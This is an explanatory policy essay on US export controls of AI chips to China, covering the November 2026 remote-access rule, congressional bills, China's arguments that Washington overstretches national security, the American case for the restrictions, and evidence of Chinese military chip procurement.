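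Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H200s in 2025 for European customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory. No chip will move, but US regulations count a change in a product's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can need a licence, as an export can. The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold, so the operator has to apply for a licence. It would not have to for 500 chips. It would still need a licence if it split the 1,000 chips equally between two buildings but ran them as one system, because the threshold also applies to "linked data centres".

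BIS judges these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exported.

The licence requirement has applied since 19 November 2026, with two exceptions. Some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. The 90-day period mentioned in news reports applies only to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the affected companies before the rule was published. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

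The rule's other main provision requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them to China or another restricted buyer. This applies even when the recipient has no connection with China, so a supplier would need a licence to ship to a Brazilian university. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Chips can therefore go to an American cloud company's data centre in Johor without a licence, but not to a Malaysian competitor's. Both companies need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

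The Commerce Secretary can add countries. BIS also listed penalties, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, for governments that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The drafting of the rule was also unusual. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule may also lead to legal disputes. In it, BIS makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, and Morrison Foerster called those claims "contestable".

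### The bills before Congress

BIS can change its rules very quickly, as it did in January, and many members of Congress want limits that an administration cannot relax by itself. They are trying to set those limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

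The attempt to add chip controls to the bill was already news when Xi spoke. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported it early on 17 July, Shanghai time, a few hours before the speech. The two governments were disputing new chip controls that week, which makes it a little more likely that his audience thought of chips.

The measures under discussion in July were the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where a chip is, to make smuggling harder. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

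The AI Overwatch Act would affect Nvidia most directly. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already presumes that it will deny licenses for those chips, so the immediate effect on sales might be small. But the president could no longer approve sales by changing a policy, as the administration did with the H200. H200 sales could apparently continue case by case.

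On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's more cautious report that Scott had "signaled his support". Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

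### Approvals and deliveries

The administration has approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). It is unclear how many of those chips have arrived. A licence allows Nvidia to ship, but the customer still has to place an order, an American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese authorities have to let them in. NPR reported that those authorities were discouraging such purchases in late 2025. The approved total is therefore an upper limit on licensed deliveries, which could be far lower.

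It also doesn't measure how much American computing power Chinese companies have, because some have been renting it abroad and others may have obtained chips illegally. Nash reported that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

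## China's case that national security is being overstretched

China does not object to export controls as such. *中国的出口管制* ("China's Export Controls"), a 2021 policy paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes them as normal international practice. It says that fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory controls are increasingly important for keeping the peace, and objects only to their abuse. Those three adjectives are closer to a test than anything in Xi's speech. A critic could apply them to the chip controls, which cover much civilian trade and treat Chinese buyers differently from most others.

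The Chinese case has four parts. Officials usually state them in a sentence or two, while scholars at Chinese universities argue some of them at greater length.

### Civilian uses

Most AI chips go into commercial data centres, where they run chatbots, recommend videos or search for new drugs, but the American licence requirement covers civilian as well as military buyers in China. Older controls on nuclear and chemical weapons mostly targeted specialised materials or suspicious buyers. The chip rule, by contrast, covers China's whole civilian economy in order to reach its army. This is what Chinese officials mean when they say the concept of security has grown too wide.

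China has made the nearest official version of this argument at the United Nations. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China has often argued there that export controls infringe on states' right to benefit from scientific cooperation, and has accused some governments of abusing the controls for strategic or economic ends that "have little to do with non-proliferation".

Chinese companies and diplomats made similar points about the October 2022 chip rules. The China Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "troubled" that Washington was using national security to justify each discriminatory trade measure, according to *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning argued that markets and business choices had shaped global supply chains, and that curbs "for political purposes" would destabilise them,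 according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*.

The argument depends on the doubtful premise that a state may restrict a product for security reasons only if dangerous uses make up a large enough share of the total. Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on how bad the dangerous use would be. Most enriched uranium fuels power stations, but no government with nuclear weapons, including China's, thinks anyone should be free to buy it.

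China therefore also has to argue either that the chips would do little for its army or that Washington could keep them from the army with a narrower rule. The second claim has become easier to make since January 2026, when BIS opened H200 sales to case-by-case review. A Chinese official can ask why screening buyers was not enough for the weaker chips that Washington restricted earlier, if it is enough for the H200.

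Some American specialists agree that the controls have spread too far. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "mission creep": American law limits export controls to genuine national security concerns, but governments increasingly impose them without allies and bargain over them in trade deals.

### Other countries' choices

The second part of China's case is that the United States extends its controls to business in other countries, such as Malaysia. A Chinese company may want to rent a chip made in Taiwan and installed by a Malaysian company, and the United States still claims a say in whether it can. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction", a term they borrowed from American law and use for any attempt by Washington to govern what people do abroad. China's commerce ministry used the term together with the overstretching charge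 in October 2025, when the United States blacklisted more Chinese companies, according to *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*.

The argument assumes that the country where a chip is located has the right to decide who may use it. On this view, Washington does not get a permanent veto just because the chip was made with American software or machinery.

Some states defend applying export controls abroad by saying that international law permits whatever it does not forbid. The legal scholar Ma Mingjun (2024) rejects this defence in *反思出口管制法域外适用* ("Rethinking the Extraterritorial Application of Export Control Law"), because rules that apply abroad affect other states' sovereignty and interests. Ma argues that a state has to show that its rule fits one of the recognised grounds for jurisdiction, such as the nationality of the person it is regulating. One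 of the main points in dispute is whether a product's origin is a sufficient ground.

Ma Mingjun also concedes more than Chinese officials do. Ma accepts that governments have to apply export controls abroad to make them work, since a buyer could otherwise import a product and ship it on. Ma also admits that parts of the relevant international law are vague or outdated, which is one reason they have not restrained states much. Ma's argument would limit third-country rules but leave room for some of them.

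The argument is strongest against the remote access rule of November 2026, because the Malaysian operator and the Chinese customer may both want the deal and their governments may both allow it. It is much weaker when another country itself chooses to restrict trade. In April 2024, Japan announced plans for its own export controls on semiconductors and related items. China's commerce ministry blamed an "over-generalization of national security concepts" and urged Tokyo to reconsider (TechNode, 2024). If the objection were only that Washington overrides other countries' choices, Japan's choice would deserve the same respect as Malaysia's. Chinese officials could answer that Washington had pressed Japan to act, but then their complaint would be about diplomatic pressure, not American law.

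### Equal security

The third part is the principle in the second half of Xi's sentence, that no country should put its own security above that of others. Diplomats call this *indivisible security*. It goes back to Cold War Europe, where the Soviet bloc and the West recognised the "indivisibility of security" in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In a 1999 charter, European and North American governments promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of other states, and affirmed each state's right to choose its own alliances. Russia later cited that promise when it objected to NATO's expansion, and NATO governments replied by citing the right to choose alliances.

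China made the principle part of its Global Security Initiative, which it proposed in April 2022. Yu (2024), in *全球安全倡议* ("The Global Security Initiative"), described the initiative as extending into international affairs the "holistic approach to national security", Xi's doctrine since 2014, which by then covered 20 fields. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, released in February 2023, calls for international security mechanisms and standards for AI, with broad participation and consensus.

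To apply the principle to chips, China has to show that losing access to them makes it less secure, not just poorer. Its government evidently believes so. The Chinese text of *China's National Security in the New Era*, a policy paper the State Council Information Office published in 2025, lists among the country's risks that others still control some of its key technologies (一些关键核心技术仍受制于人). The official English translation omits this clause. China must also hold that its loss counts for as much as America's gain. Its Ministry of Commerce came close to saying this in September 2025, when it accused the United States of placing its own interests above others' development.

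The most persuasive form of the argument appeals to American self-interest. A country's efforts to make itself safer may leave it less safe, because a rival that feels insecure as a result will build up its army, stockpile what it can and help its friends do the same. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*.

But the principle can't settle a dispute between two countries that both have reason to be afraid. An American official could say that selling advanced chips to China also violates it, because the sales make Taiwan and Japan less secure.

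The principle also fits awkwardly with the charge of overstretching. If being cut off from AI chips threatens China's security, then AI chips are a security matter, and it is harder to accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of security by treating them that way. China can't easily say that the American rules concern only ordinary trade, though it can still argue that they are too broad or unfair.

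### Development

The fourth part treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that poorer countries need in order to develop. It rests on the premise, stated by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". After Xi's speech, the Fudan University scholar Jiang (2026) defended the sentence on overstretching in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (roughly, "Important Paths to Better Global AI Governance"), and described opposition to "arbitrary technological barriers" as part of making AI serve the common good. Jiang warned that new forms of inequality were growing while a few countries held the most advanced technology.

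China's case also assumes that American controls keep AI from poorer countries. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a Fudan report for the Shanghai conference by Yao and other colleagues of Jiang, said only that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards "may" constrain smaller countries' policies and make cooperation more expensive. It attributed the "intelligence divide" between rich and poor countries mainly to poor infrastructure, high costs, weak support for local languages, and governments with little capacity to regulate AI or influence the international rules. When Xi spoke, many developing countries could buy AI chips without an American licence but were short of money, electricity and engineers.

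The November 2026 rule made the argument stronger, because its licence requirement covers developing countries such as Brazil and Indonesia.

Controls on China could also hurt poorer countries indirectly. Jiang credits free Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen with making AI research and applications more accessible. If Chinese developers get less computing power, the models they give away may be worse, which would hurt people in Kenya or Laos even if no rule mentioned them. Yao and colleagues describe a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips. This case shows that other countries rely on Chinese models but also have some alternative to American chips.

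China has its own interest in the principle because it would gain more than most countries from an equal right to buy the best chips. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argued that Beijing was using the 2023 initiative partly to protect its own access to AI. China's self-interest is no reason to reject its argument, but it does make developing countries convenient allies.

### From Huawei to Shanghai

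The complaint was at least seven years old when Xi made it in Shanghai. On 15 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 70 of its affiliates to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which suppliers cannot send controlled American goods without a licence. The next day the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman, Gao Feng, said China opposed "generalizing the concept of national security and abusing export control policies", according to the transcript, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (May 16, 2019)*. English versions of Chinese officials' statements still use both "generalizing" and "overstretching".

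The question Gao was answering also covered an American executive order against foreign telecommunications equipment that Washington considered a security risk. He said of the order that governments should not use national security as a tool of protectionism. So from the beginning the complaint covered both what Chinese companies could buy and what they could sell, which is one reason reporters in 2026 could connect it with such different policies.

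Gao repeated the charge in late June 2019, by which time the United States had blacklisted 47 Chinese companies and organisations that year, by the ministry's count. In *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (June 27, 2019)*, he demanded that Washington lift its restrictions on Huawei immediately. He also answered the American security claim with one of his own, saying that the restrictions threatened the security of global supply chains. A year later, the same warning was prominent in the Chinese statements summarised in *China's View of the United States' Expanded Use of Export Controls* (2020), from CNAS, another Washington think tank.

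The day after BIS issued the chip rules on 7 October 2022, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony", AP reported. Six days later she accused it of overstretching national security. The official response was otherwise muted, which ChinaTalk attributed partly to the upcoming Communist Party congress.

After that, China's standard wording was that Washington overstretches national security, abuses export controls and disrupts supply chains. The commerce ministry used it on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip rules (Business Today, 2023). The ministry repeated it in April 2026, when a House committee passed the Match Act, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee's Passage*. In early June, after BIS said that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed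 a licence, ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls "in the name of national security" (Business Today, *China Accuses US Of Undermining Global Semiconductor Supply Order*, 2026).

This language appeared later in China's main statements on AI governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative was released on the same day as the commerce ministry's protest in October 2023, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, connected it with the new American rules. The initiative's passage closest to chip controls opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", but doesn't mention national security. Premier Li Qiang also complained about access at the 2025 World AI Conference. He warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would reserve AI for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of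 chips and computing power among the obstacles, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

In the meantime the phrase had become official doctrine. In the preface to its 2025 policy paper on national security, the State Council Information Office wrote that China "opposes overstretching the concept of national security" and gives weight to other countries' security as well as its own. The phrase, previously a spokesman's reply to foreign governments, now also described Beijing's own behaviour. Chinese legal scholars had taken it up too. *国家安全泛化的国际经济法规制* (2025) examines how international economic law might restrain such overstretching.

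### What was new in July 2026

Xi had used the phrase in July 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses practical SCO cooperation to speed up economic recovery* (2023). He asked the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group of Asian and European states led by China and Russia, to oppose "protectionism, unilateral sanctions and the overstretching of national security". The second half of his 2026 Shanghai sentence was close to what his government had been saying since 2022.

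In 2023 the phrase was one item in a list of economic complaints. Xi's speech in Shanghai brought it to a new venue and applied it to AI as a whole, alongside his advice on keeping the technology safe. Xi has rarely given public speeches on AI. Rebecca Arcesati pointed out in the DigiChina forum that his fullest earlier remarks came from study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and that outsiders had seen only summaries.

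The trade complaint had become a proposed rule for governing AI, which Xi put to an audience of foreign leaders. That gave it a better chance of winning support abroad. A government that has no quarrel with Washington over chips may still like a general rule against using security as a pretext, especially if it fears that a foreign supplier could cut it off.

### "AI hegemony" and distillation

Ten days after the speech, the two governments were arguing about how Chinese companies build their AI models. American officials alleged that Chinese companies had distilled American models, which means sending a strong model many questions and training another model on its answers. Distillation can transfer some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. The officials were reportedly considering investigations and sanctions.

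On 27 July China's commerce ministry called this a typical example of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and threatened to take "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. It also gave several reasons for rejecting them:

- Chinese companies had released their models at about the same time as the leading American ones, and some Chinese models led the world in certain fields.
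- Many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and some American multinationals called distillation a common industry practice.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off access to open Chinese models.

The point about timing is weaker than it sounds, because a company that releases a model in the same week as an American rival could have trained it on the rival's previous model, though probably not on the new one. The start-ups' appeal suggests that Americans find Chinese models useful, but it does not show how Chinese companies made them.

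The charge of a double standard is stronger, though it depends on whether a model's developer permits distillation. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that expressly allows it, so American companies are free to distil R1. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a Chinese company that distilled OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would probably be breaking a contract. The ministry's complaint has more force on the question of whether a broken contract justifies government sanctions.

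The charge that Washington "overstretches" national security criticises the reason it gives, while the charge of "hegemony" concerns its motive, which Chinese officials take to be staying ahead. The hegemony charge better suited the American complaint about distillation, which was mainly about copying. It also updated the complaint of "sci-tech hegemony" that Mao Ning had made in 2022.

### The November statements

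BIS announced the remote access rule on Monday 16 November, and both Chinese ministries responded the next day. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the overstretching charge and called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in Xinhua's summary. He also accused Washington of interfering with normal trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries. The rule suited this argument about other countries' choices because it restricts shipments to five of them.

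The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also complained that the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed, but asked for talks. Trump was due in Shenzhen within days for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Xi was to host, and a trade truce between the two countries was to end in January, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026).

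The United States went ahead, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It is unclear whether China has carried out its threat. The ministry had not named a measure or a deadline, so Beijing could wait for the outcome of the talks without visibly backing down.

By then Chinese officials were using the phrase for much more than chips. On 29 July Mao Ning had used it against an American ban on importing humanoid robots, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). In October the foreign ministry used it against a ban on DeepSeek in US government agencies, Global Times reported. The DeepSeek ban is a poor example of overstretching, because restricting the software a government's own officials may use is about as narrow as a security measure can be. Using the same phrase for all these policies shows that Beijing objects to them, but not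 where it thinks the proper limit lies.

It is also unclear whether Xi himself repeated the phrase that autumn, either at his Washington summit with Trump in September or at APEC in November. He had little need to, since his ministries made the charge whenever the US issued a new rule.

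## The American case for the restrictions

The White House and the State Department do not appear to have replied directly to Xi's speech in Shanghai, though someone at the Commerce Department or in Congress may have done so with little publicity. On the day of the speech, *Will Trump's primetime speech affect summit with Xi Jinping?* (Datoc and Quarshie, 2026) considered whether Trump's new accusation that China had interfered in the 2020 election would spoil the summit planned for September. When the two leaders met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). That exchange covered the safety half of Xi's speech but not his complaint about national security.

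The American case therefore has to come from the texts of the rules, officials' speeches and supporters outside government. In outline, the argument is that a developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models, and China can't make enough of them. Those models have military, intelligence and cyber uses. A chip sold to a civilian company in China may end up being used for military work, and Washington can't reliably check, so it restricts the chip itself.

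### Why the chip

Training a leading model takes data, skilled people, algorithms and compute. Export controls can do little about the first three, because people can copy information in seconds and take their skills to another country. Compute is easier to control because it depends on chips, which are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government can count chips, license their export and occasionally inspect them.

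The restrictions work only if China can't make up the shortage itself. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council and then briefly for Trump's State Department, argued in 2025 that it can't. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said the right measure is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. A country with weaker chips can largely compensate by linking more of them together, if it can make enough.

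McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be about 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei planned for the same year. If Nvidia made seven or eight million chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match them. McGuire cited a press forecast that Huawei would make 600,000 in 2026. He thought China would find chips harder to make at home than electric cars or solar panels, because it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

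Some of those figures are now out of date. By June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips that year, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). That is several times the forecast McGuire used, though still a small fraction of 200 million. Chinese developers trained over 90% of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

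### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first general chip rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the purpose of such controls. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Earlier governments had used what he called a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough.

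The two policies differ in what happens when American chips improve. If Washington allows sales to China of any chip that is two generations old, each new Nvidia generation makes an older one available to Chinese buyers, and the gap between the two countries stays about the same. If Washington instead keeps the limit fixed, the gap grows every year as American chips improve and the chips it allows China to buy stay the same.

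Sullivan's reason was that computing is a "force multiplier" that speeds up progress in almost every other field, so a small lead in chips can become a large one elsewhere. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan added that the old policy had assumed China was an imitator that would always be a few steps behind. A fixed lead of two generations is less reassuring if China might overtake the United States.

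The speech also gives Chinese critics some of their strongest evidence. Sullivan called leadership in each of three fields, computing, biotechnology and clean energy, "a national security imperative". He said the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could go beyond prevention to harm an adversary and wear down its forces. The goal of keeping as large a lead as possible also sets no point at which the lead is large enough, whereas under the older policy an official could at least say when a chip had become safe to sell.

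Supporters in Congress often give the two aims together. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told The New York Times that the country needed export controls "to protect our advantage in the A.I. race" and to avoid arming China. Those aims overlap, but a rule could serve one without the other. For example, keeping chips from Chinese film studios would protect the American lead but do little to limit China's military.

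The Trump administration has not kept to Sullivan's aim. In January 2026 it opened Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, which was closer to the old sliding scale because the H200 is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. McGuire had already criticised selling China chips slightly better than China's own best, because it gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are.

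### The reasons BIS gave

BIS has to explain its rules when it publishes them, and its explanations have changed.

| | October 2022 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies |
| Main reason | China uses advanced computing for its armed forces and for surveillance | The United States must keep its technological superiority and its leadership in AI | Rented chips can train models that support military and intelligence work |
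| Dangers named | Nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, monitoring of citizens | Chinese computing capabilities exceeding American ones, and loss of chip supply for American buyers | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms, disinformation |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the most detailed explanation in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, plan logistics, run autonomous systems and improve the calculations behind weapons design. BIS cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and four already blacklisted Chinese organisations that had worked on supercomputers thought to serve nuclear weapons research. It also cited human rights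 grounds, applying a presumption of denial to most licence applications partly because Chinese authorities used AI to track citizens.

BIS acknowledged that chipmaking equipment had great commercial promise, including in health care and transport, and did not claim that the technology was mainly military. It also promised to replace its controls on advanced chips with multilateral ones if a relevant group of countries adopted them.

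In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different justification, saying that the United States needed to maintain its "technological superiority" and that the new conditions would help ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed American ones. Any lead would meet that standard, which is much lower than Sullivan's. BIS's statement of reasons did not mention military-civil fusion, nuclear weapons or surveillance. The rule still prohibited sales for military uses, but BIS no longer presented Chinese military use as the main reason for the policy.

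Part of the difference arises because BIS was tightening the controls in 2022 and loosening them in 2026, and officials who loosen a rule have no reason to dwell on the dangers. But if the dangers described in 2022 were real, BIS needed to show in the January rule why an H200 posed less of a threat than the weaker chips it had refused to license, and the rule's explanation of the policy contains little on that.

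The 2022 rule was largely about what Chinese institutions would do with powerful computers, such as simulate a nuclear explosion. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November was mostly about the AI models a company could train or run on rented chips. Officials added cyber-attacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms to the threats they cited. They also wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. That includes companies that don't supply the army. In its press release, the bureau said it also wanted other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

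### Why Washington doesn't trust the buyer

American officials say that Chinese companies cannot reliably promise to keep chips from the military, so Washington cannot sell to the honest ones and refuse the rest. They attribute this to *military-civil fusion*, China's strategy of sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces.

American law already prohibited Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew what they were contributing to. BIS said in 2022 that military-civil fusion makes it harder for exporters to tell what an item is for. It therefore began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping to make the most advanced chips in China, even when they can't determine what the chips will be used for. The same reasoning supports controls on the chips themselves.

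In one example from procurement documents, a branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, agreed to pay a commercial company called Paratera 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on its processors, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips stay in an ordinary data centre and the army sends its calculations over a network. Inspectors therefore have no shipment to stop, and a buyer could truthfully promise that the chips would never leave the building.

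At least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for ties to the military, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products, but companies that sell Nvidia's technology in China and also have military customers could easily pass chips to them.

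Other evidence for the restrictions is weaker than it first looks. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the American research group C4ADS, reported that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS warned that the buyers' academic status could obscure military links. But the stated purposes in its examples included medical AI, a smart classroom and remote control of a container terminal, and the military links were sometimes thin. Peking University, for instance, has "indirect ties" to the defence industry, as do most large technical universities in China and the United States.

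Checking buyers is also slow outside China. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The case was still open in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, officials let diplomacy delay a security measure, which weakens the claim that the danger is urgent.

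The January rule fits badly with this argument because it relies on H200 buyers to screen their own customers. Either screening has improved or the administration decided that some risk was acceptable.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The largest public collection of evidence is in John Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026). Costello, a former White House cyber official who now works for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip model.

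Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other chip. The A800, a slower version that Nvidia made for China, appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare. In January 2024 one cyber unit sought four servers with A100 chips and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US blacklist since 2015.

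These records are good evidence of what the army wanted but weaker evidence of what it has. The New York Times and The Wire China both reported that the records show suppliers agreed to deliver chips but do not document the deliveries. Costello nevertheless told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, a stronger claim than the records support.

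The totals also mix periods with different rules. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until the autumn of 2022, and the 70 records WireScreen counted for the A800 date from the roughly twelve months when it was legal to sell. Many of these requests are therefore evidence of military interest in American chips but not of evasion. Requests for the H100 are better evidence of evasion, because Washington restricted that chip almost from the start.

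McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached similar conclusions from thousands of AI-related military documents. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures, using AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to press reports summarised by the OECD's AI incident monitor in *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026), military-linked universities have also sought the H200, which BIS now considers licensing for China.

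McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many of the requests require domestic technology. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that advanced AI systems run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military requested, and that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces.

Rizzo's comparison is fair for training a leading model but not for most military work. A unit that wants to crack passwords or run an existing model may need only a few servers. But these small numbers are also a problem for supporters of the controls, because sixteen chips are easy to move and no licensing system is likely to keep every such shipment out of a country of 1.4 billion people. Costello himself found that the controls had caused failed tenders and delays, but that military buyers adapted in about a year.

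McFaul and Bresnick also found military requests for systems built on DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek trained on American-designed chips. This supports broad controls much better than their other finding, because it shows that the PLA doesn't have to buy the chips if it can use models that Chinese companies trained on them. One unit wanted a system to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another wanted one to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

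A request for a drone-command system doesn't mean that anyone built a working one. But McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories produce China's best models and that the army adopts them. If so, restricting the laboratories' compute should eventually weaken the army's AI too. A large training cluster uses tens of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than a few smuggled servers.

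### What the best models can do

The case also depends on how dangerous leading models are, and supporters have stronger evidence on this than they had in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, tested OpenAI's models on a "cyber range", a simulated company network for practising attacks. Designers plant weaknesses in most such ranges, but this one, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, and specialists had reviewed its security design.

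GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

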